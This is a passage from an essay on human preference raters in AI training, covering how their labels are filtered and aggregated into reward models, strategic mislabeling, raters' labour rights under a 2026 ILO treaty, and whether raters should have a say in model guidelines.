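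Clarifying guidelines may also raise agreement by helping raters follow instructions. For the original HelpSteer2 ratings, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 while NVIDIA and its vendor clarified the guidelines on unusual cases, added reviews and removed untrusted raters. Dropping the most disputed responses then raised it to 0.791. NVIDIA and the vendor excluded about half of all the labels they collected, and the agreement figures don't separate the effect of the clearer guidelines from that of the removals.

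This filtering may well have produced better training data. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 chose the designated better answer 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on Anthropic's 2022 data. But the datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so filtering alone can't explain the gap. The test also designates one better answer per question, which favors training data with disagreement removed.

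Wang and colleagues say a wide spread suggests that a task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. A developer that wants its own judgment carried out can correct the raters if they missed something, but has to make a decision if the task was subjective. Deleting the pair does neither, and the finished model will still answer messages from tired users by generalising from other pairs, which other raters judged.

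### How the reward model counts votes

Training a reward model combines raters' labels in a particular way, even if the developer never holds a vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when labels depend on "hidden context", which is information the reward model doesn't have, such as who the rater was or which instruction the rater was following.

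They proved that standard training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank the soothing reply first, the gentle referral second and the alarming reply last. The other 40% rank the referral first, the alarming reply second and the soothing one last.

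| Reply | Beats soothing | Beats referral | Beats alarming | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Referral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Alarming | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the soothing reply to the referral, but the reward model will score the referral higher because every rater prefers the referral to the alarming reply. Without the alarming reply, the soothing one would have scored higher. The developer can therefore change which reply scores highest by choosing which replies to show raters, probably without noticing.

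Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the raters have high incomes and each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain ten. Mentioning it is worth $0.2\times 10-0.8\times 1=1.2$ points on average, but 80% of the labels count against it. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. To weigh strong needs against mild annoyance, the developer has to collect information besides comparisons.

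Their experiment used Anthropic's 2022 data, which included some labels for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Combining labels from raters who had correctly followed different instructions produced a compromise that neither instruction described.

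Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer using this method can decide how much a serious objection should count after collecting the labels, without deleting any of them.

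Jury learning makes the developer's choice of whose labels count more explicit. Gordon and colleagues point out that majority voting settles this without anyone having to decide. In their system, the operator must choose a jury and can vary it by subject, for example by adding religious jurors for comments about religion. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. Its predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

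Letting an operator pick a jury of raters comes closest to restoring raters' authority after labeling, because the operator can see the disagreement and has to choose a side. But a jury can include only people whose views are in the data, so if nobody with chronic fatigue labeled anything, no jury can include their judgment.

### Raters who label strategically

Once raters know how a developer combines their labels, they may have a reason to mislabel. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that developers should therefore treat data collection as an incentive design problem. In the Borda example, supporters of the soothing reply could falsely rank the referral below the alarming reply. If just over a third of them (about 20% of all raters) did so, the referral's score would fall below 60% and the soothing reply would win.

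*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one strategic rater can be enough to ruin the result in the worst case. In its example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The paper also proves that any method that prevents such manipulation by always making honest labeling the best strategy will, in some cases, achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction with $k$ raters, or one fortieth with 40 raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed voter's preference or choose between two fixed options.

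As a partial remedy, they propose estimating each rater's priorities separately and taking the median, which a single extreme rater can't move far. Under extra assumptions, raters then have almost no reason to lie, and the result approaches the best one as the number of raters and labels grows. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is more reassuring about ordinary training. It considers raters who can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. In that limiting case, under the paper's assumptions, training approaches a rule that puts each issue to a separate vote and gives raters no reason to lie.

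These results are mathematical and don't come from observing paid raters. A contractor who earns an hourly wage and never learns how the developer combines labels can hardly plan such a campaign, and may not care how the model turns out. Filtering gives contractors a more ordinary reason to mislabel. If a vendor removes people who disagree with their colleagues, a rater who needs the work has an incentive to report what the others are likely to say. Agreement will rise, but the developer will learn less about what each rater thinks.

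### Whether a veto makes the developer the author

The developer still decides whether to release the model or retrain it, so one could argue that everything in the model is the developer's own. An anthology is its editor's work, even though the editor wrote none of the poems, because the editor could have left any of them out. Coyne similarly holds that if raters merely extend the developer's judgment, the developer may overrule any label it thinks wrong, so the labels that remain are there with its permission.

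The comparison works well for decisions the developer makes, such as whom to hire, which answers to show and which labels to delete. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports it, because choosing different raters changed the model without changing anyone's judgment.

The comparison with a poetry editor works less well for individual labels, because an editor reads the poems. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which makes roughly 200,000 comparisons or more. If OpenAI's researchers had reread a thousand of them, they would have checked at most about half a percent, and the other labels would have been whatever the contractors chose. In agency law, a principal generally can't ratify an agent's unauthorised act without knowing the material facts, and a developer that has never seen a label is in a similar position.

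The developer can reply that it doesn't need to read labels because it can test the model. It can ask the finished model what to do about tiredness and retrain it if it dislikes the answer. One test may reveal the effect of thousands of labels. Anthropic did something like this in 2022, when its researchers noticed that early models kept recommending therapy and changed the mix of training prompts.

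This is a real control, but it catches only what somebody notices and has a view about. The people doing the testing may also be raters. Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT's quality mainly by how often contractors preferred its answers. If the contractors shared a preference for reassuring answers, a model that had learned to give them would have scored well, and OpenAI would have had little reason to retrain it.

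A developer could review far more comparisons than it does. Reviewing 200,000 at one minute each would take one person about 83 working weeks, which a large company can afford. If it leaves them unread to save money, it is responsible for letting raters decide the cases the guidelines leave open, but the rater still judged how much to frighten a tired user.

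## What developers would owe raters who are constituents

A developer can owe raters several things for different reasons, and most of them don't depend on the rater being a constituent. Even if the contractor who ranked the replies to the tired user did decide how much an honest warning may frighten people, that alone wouldn't show that OpenAI owed the contractor a say in the model.

| What the developer would owe | What has to be true of the rater |
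|---|---|
| Fair pay, safe conditions and honest terms | They do paid work for the developer |
| Clear guidance, recorded reasons, a way to contest rulings, and public acknowledgement that raters' judgment shaped the model | They decide cases that the guidelines leave open |
| A say in the guidelines, representative selection, and protection against removal for dissent | They have standing to help decide what the model becomes |

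### Pay, safety and honest terms

Viewing raters as instruments doesn't justify paying them badly. A rater who only checks whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g makes no judgment of their own, but the developer still owes them the same hourly pay as anyone else, even if it later discards the batch.

Fair pay has to cover all the time the job takes. The Communications Workers of America lists unpaid training among the complaints of US data workers. If a vendor pays $20 an hour for 30 hours of labeling and nothing for ten hours of reading guidelines and taking tests, the real rate is $15 an hour. Longer guidelines would lower it further, so the developer would gain more control over its labels at the raters' expense.

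Honest terms state what material raters will see, how the vendor will monitor them and what could end their job. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reports an accusation that Scale AI, which helped supply InstructGPT's contractors, spied on AI trainers. Secret monitoring would wrong raters whether or not they had any discretion.

These duties now have some international backing. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on work people get through digital platforms. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the treaty covers data labelling and content moderation, and passed by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, voted against it.

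The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) gives all platform workers some protections, including a safe working environment, freedom of association and clear information about their pay. It guarantees a minimum wage only to employees, but asks governments to consider extending it to the self-employed. Platforms must also tell people about automated monitoring before they start work. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and takes effect twelve months after two have done so, in June 2027 at the earliest.

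The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several large developers, published similar voluntary guidelines in 2022 for buying what it calls data enrichment, which includes labeling. Under these guidelines, developers should pay at least a local living wage, try out each task before launching it, give workers "verified instructions" (the phrase Google used about its own practice) and keep a regular channel of communication open. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies behave, reports that some practitioners have begun writing internal guidelines on annotators' pay and conditions, and that several teams have tried new pay structures, mental health support and better contact between engineers and annotators. This is progress, but these examples don't show what a typical rater gets.

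A developer that hires raters through a vendor sets the budget, the deadline and the length of the guidelines, so it has at least some responsibility for what the vendor can afford to pay. The ILO treaty lets each state decide how to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries. Courts may not accept a developer's claim that these duties belong to the vendor. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let moderators sue Meta over their dismissal, although an outsourcing company had employed them.

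Workers have also organised. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the campaign of Kenya's Data Labelers Association against low pay. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports on Data Workers United, a network that began in late November 2026 with an online meeting of more than a hundred people. The network plans to offer training, support labour disputes and possibly hold a world congress in autumn 2027. It follows examples such as the first strikes by content moderators in Spain and the works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus in Germany.

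A works council gives raters about as much formal power as anyone in this line of work has won. Under German law, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor staff, but the council has no comparable power over what the company makes. Raters with a works council could therefore contest the software that times them, but couldn't require the developer to make the model more honest with people who are ill.

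### What discretion adds

The developer owes raters more when it scores their answers on cases the guidelines leave open. Suppose a rater prefers the alarming reply, an auditor prefers the soothing one, and the rater loses points. If a rule settled the comparison, the rater made a mistake and should be able to find out which rule it was. Otherwise, the rater lost points for disagreeing with an auditor who had no rule to follow either.

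The developer could replace the label in that second case without lowering the rater's score. It needs some label to train on, and may prefer its own. A right to contest a ruling would protect the rater's record and pay without having to let the rater decide the label. It would also give the developer a list of cases its guidelines didn't cover.

The ILO treaty covers part of this. Workers can ask for a written explanation when an automated system makes a significant decision that harms their access to work, and for a review if it withholds pay or closes their account. These rights don't seem to cover a human auditor's ruling on one comparison. Even where they apply, they cover what happened to the worker, not whether the guideline was any good.

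Recorded reasons are more complicated, because writing them takes effort and can expose the writer. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked crowdworkers to reflect on how their background and experience affected their labels. Their answers revealed uncertainty and changes of mind that demographic data alone would have missed. But the reflection was emotionally demanding, and the paper calls for designs that protect anonymity and respect what people would rather not disclose. Someone who ranks the alarming reply last because a parent died of a brain tumour shouldn't have to tell a vendor why.

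A fair version of this duty would therefore fall mainly on the developer. The developer would give reasons for its rulings, so that raters could apply those reasons to the next case, and would let raters add their own in paid time if they wished. Raters' reasons might be less reliable than they look, since most people in Wu's experiment didn't report that the choice they were explaining had been swapped. The developer's reasons would still be useful as instructions even if they didn't fully match why it had made the ruling.

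Raters' discretion is also a reason for developers to disclose their guidelines. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set and apply values for their models, finds that developers often hand part of their authority to labelers, who have substantial discretion even though guidelines and onboarding have "groomed" them. Only one of the projects it examined had published its guidelines as a document. For the others, readers can't tell which questions the developer decided and which it left to raters.

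Users need this information at least as much as raters do. The tired user might reasonably want to know whether a model's bedside manner came from doctors, company policy or the preferences of a few dozen contractors. Without naming anyone, a developer could publish the number of raters, how it chose them, which trade-offs the guidelines left open and how often staff overruled labels.

Raters want acknowledgement too. At the launch of Data Workers United, according to Dachwitz, an American data worker said that people like her are the intelligence behind AI but remain invisible. Confidentiality clauses often forbid data workers from talking about their jobs. A developer may have good reason to keep unreleased models secret, but a clause that stops raters from discussing pay or a confusing rule with each other also makes it harder for them to claim anything else on the list. Both sides of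 that argument could cite the ILO treaty, because it protects freedom of association but also directs states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

### Delegates, trustees and jurors

None of this gives raters a say in what the guidelines should be. Arguing for one from their discretion alone requires assuming that whoever decides a question for others also has a stake in it that others must respect. Politics and the courts both offer counterexamples to that assumption.

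Political theorists have long argued about how closely a representative should follow the voters. A delegate votes as the voters would, while a trustee uses independent judgment about what is good for them. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would be a trustee, and six years later, facing defeat, he withdrew from the election there. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought each side was partly right. A representative must be free to judge, but must do so in the interest of the people represented, and owes them a good explanation for regularly going against their wishes.

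An InstructGPT contractor who asked which reply the researchers would have chosen was acting like a delegate. A contractor who found that the researchers had no view, and asked which reply would serve the user, was acting more like a trustee, who has far more discretion. Neither contractor is the constituent, because the constituent is whoever the contractor is acting for. Pitkin's requirement would oblige the trustee to explain unusual choices to the constituent, but it would not give the trustee a vote.

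The strongest evidence that raters exercise discretion comes from the DICES dataset. Some of the people who rated its chatbot conversations had to decide for themselves whether changing the subject was a safe reply to an offensive remark. Their choices show that they were more than delegates, but not whether they were constituents, because that depends on whose interests the labels were supposed to serve.

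Jurors are an even clearer case. They decide whether a defendant is guilty, and in many countries no court can reverse their acquittal. Yet nobody thinks jury service gives someone a special claim to help write the criminal law. Courts give jurors discretion over a verdict only if they have no personal stake in the case.

The juror also complicates the list of duties, because jurors have protection for dissent. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead, and the court fined the jurors and imprisoned those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushel, challenged his imprisonment and won, and since then English judges have not been able to punish jurors for their verdicts. The rule mainly protects defendants, who need a verdict the judge hasn't dictated.

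A developer that uses labels as evidence of public opinion has a similar reason to keep dissenting raters. That reason doesn't apply when the developer only wants raters to apply its policy. A rater who keeps marking down medical referrals because they dislike doctors then has no more claim to stay than a proofreader who won't follow the house spelling.

Labour law might protect some dissenters anyway. The ILO treaty forbids platforms from closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, and the ILO's 1958 discrimination convention lists political opinion as a discriminatory ground. If xAI dropped a rater for failing to spot "woke ideology", the rater could try arguing political discrimination in a country that had ratified both. But the 1958 convention makes an exception for the inherent requirements of a job, and xAI would probably reply that following its guidelines is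 one of them.

### Arguments for giving raters a say

If discretion doesn't give raters standing, their contribution might. InstructGPT would have been a much worse model without their labels, which required moral and practical judgment as well as time. This is a good argument for giving raters credit and better pay, but as an argument for control it would extend to too many people. The millions who wrote the model's initial training text also contributed, as did the customers who supplied the prompts, and the raters' claim isn't obviously stronger than theirs.

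Speechwriters and advertising copywriters sell something close to judgment about values, and they don't expect to control the campaign. Their example weakens the argument that such judgment differs from other contributions because people can't sell it as they sell an hour of proofreading. Deceiving these writers about the deal would wrong them, however. Similarly, a rater may think they are checking quality when the developer is treating their answers as its policy on frightening sick people. That rater has grounds to complain that nobody told them, and the developer could answer the complaint by telling them.

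A different version of the argument starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that anyone who works under a company's authority should have a vote in how it is run. If that view is right, raters should have a vote, at least where they effectively work for the developer, and so should the developer's accountants and cleaners. Because the vote would come from being governed by managers, a rater who settles hard cases would have no larger a vote than one who counts words.

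Raters could instead claim a say because the model affects them. But it also affects everyone else who uses it, and people with chronic fatigue have more at stake in this example than most raters do. If a model has 100 million users and each gets an equal say, forty raters together have 0.00004% of the total. People who don't use the model but are affected by it, such as those whose jobs it may replace, could also be given a say. Raters would be prominent among them, but far from the only ones.

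Raters have to work under the guidelines, and in that respect the guidelines affect them more than anyone else. A rule that raters must read every description of self-harm to the end before scoring it determines what their day is like. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the technology they would use on the job. By that precedent, raters have a strong claim to help decide the time limits, the interface and how much disturbing material one person sees. That claim doesn't extend to how frank the model should be with patients.

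The remaining argument, that raters speak for the public, is the only one that could justify giving them real authority over the model. In Coyne's account, it requires a representative pool and the developer's consent, and ordinary raters don't meet these conditions. *Decoding Alignment* reports that the great majority of annotators in the projects it surveyed were under 35 and highly educated. Even a random sample of forty people would be a poor guide to public opinion on a divisive question, because its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, compared with about three for a sample of a thousand.

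A developer also cannot owe representative selection to the raters it already has. To make a pool of young graduates representative, it would have to replace most of them. If there is such a duty, the developer owes it to the public, and existing raters are more likely to lose than gain from it. Long service would also be a problem, because someone who has spent two years learning a developer's guidelines no longer judges quite as they did when they started.

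Coyne separates representation from diversity, and diversity is easier to defend as a goal for a small pool of raters. People in a particular situation may foresee harms that outsiders miss, so a developer that wants to know how a reply could hurt patients has reason to hire some patients as raters, whatever their share of the population. Their judgments would be valuable evidence, but the developer wouldn't be obliged to follow them.

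### Costs to the public and to accountability

Giving raters power over the guidelines could also harm users. Suppose raters vote 24 to 16 for a rule that any answer mentioning a symptom must recommend seeing a doctor. The rule would appeal to raters paid by the task because it is quick to apply, but users would get many needless referrals. Raters' interests in the guidelines differ from users', and users can't vote raters out.

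The developer also has a claim, since Coyne argues from property rights that it may choose the model's tone. That seems right, provided that tone stays separate from substance. In the tired user's case, the two may not stay separate. A company that asks for a cheerful voice will tend to get the soothing reply, which could change the substance by telling a sick person that they are healthy.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in AI governance generally. He argues, among other things, that it duplicates existing institutions, that it demands resources and so creates injustices of its own, and that it is a poor remedy for the wrongs that prompted the demand. He would rather make existing administration more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply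 that several common arguments against democratizing AI seem plausible but rest on misconceptions, and identify eight such traps.

The two sides are arguing about the public, and neither argument gives raters a strong claim to decide. If Himmelreich is right, there is no good case for handing decisions to a broad public, still less to a small group that a vendor recruited. If the defenders of democratization are right, the claim belongs to people who live with AI systems, most of whom have never labeled anything. Himmelreich's point about the wrong response applies especially well to raters who complain of low wages and arbitrary scores, because a vote on the model's honesty policy would fix neither problem.

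Spreading authority can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) call it "agency laundering" when someone dodges blame by bringing a technology or process into a decision and letting it stop others from demanding an account of the result. Coyne compares agency laundering to misattribution, in which a company describes its raters as more independent than they were and so appears to share the blame with them.

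A developer that meets its duty of disclosure by saying "our raters' judgment shaped the model" is honestly acknowledging the raters, but also giving itself a convenient excuse. If it says raters decided, it should also say who could have overruled them and how often anyone did. Even if the raters really had the last word, a court or a newspaper would be unlikely to hold a panel of hourly contractors responsible instead of the developer.

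### Asking people other than the raters

Developers have begun to consult outsiders, mostly the public or users, about how models should behave. The most informative exercise is *Collective alignment* (2025), for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each participant looked at five to twenty prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

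That is very nearly a rater's job, but OpenAI used the results differently. It had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Model Spec and sent them through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

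The 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the AI model doing the ranking had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore be with earlier raters rather than with the Model Spec itself. If so, raters' judgments helped measure public support for rules the raters never got to discuss.

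The exercise gave participants only a limited say in the guidelines. OpenAI picked the prompts, required participants to read English, and did not check with them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It was also less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits and names legitimacy as an open concern. It consulted the participants in earnest, since their answers led to changes, but they had no power to insist on any.

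Anthropic has asked far more people about their general hopes and concerns. In late 2025 it surveyed 51,993 Americans in a nationally representative poll, and its *Hard questions* initiative also draws on a survey of 81,000 Claude users. These polls meet the test of representative selection better than any pool of raters, but a developer can't tell from someone's hope about AI in medicine which of two replies to prefer.

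*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) came closer to giving people a say over the rules themselves. Members of the public proposed and voted on principles through Polis, an online platform for group deliberation, and researchers trained a model to follow the resulting principles. It remains an exception. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that developers' published constitutions do not come from a democratic process that would signal the consent of the people they affect. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and governments.

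Calling any of this participation can mislead. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, by which they mean a long-term partnership that gives people some means of redress. They warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation presents work or consultation as justice. Labeling is participation as work. Their advice on work is modest, and a developer can follow it without pretending that workers are partners. They recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out, paying them fairly and supporting those who moderate content.

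Others have made the same complaint about data work. Sharvari Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, describes organisations that present underpaid labeling and moderation as community engagement, and others that consult communities only after making the main decisions. *Power to the People?* (2022) recommends asking who mainly benefits from an exercise, since participation can empower people or co-opt them. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) places forms of participation on a scale that starts with "transactional preference elicitation", in which people are paid for their preferences. An ordinary preference label belongs at that end of the scale, however much discretion the rater used.

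A developer that called its raters constituents, while paying them by the task and dropping those who disagreed, would be washing in this sense. If it instead called them workers whose judgment it buys and sometimes relies on, it would promise less and be easier to hold to its word. It could still make inexpensive improvements. OpenAI, for example, already has a procedure for turning disagreements from members of the public into proposed changes to its Model Spec. It could send its raters' recurring objections through the same review and tell them the outcome, without first deciding whether they represent anybody.
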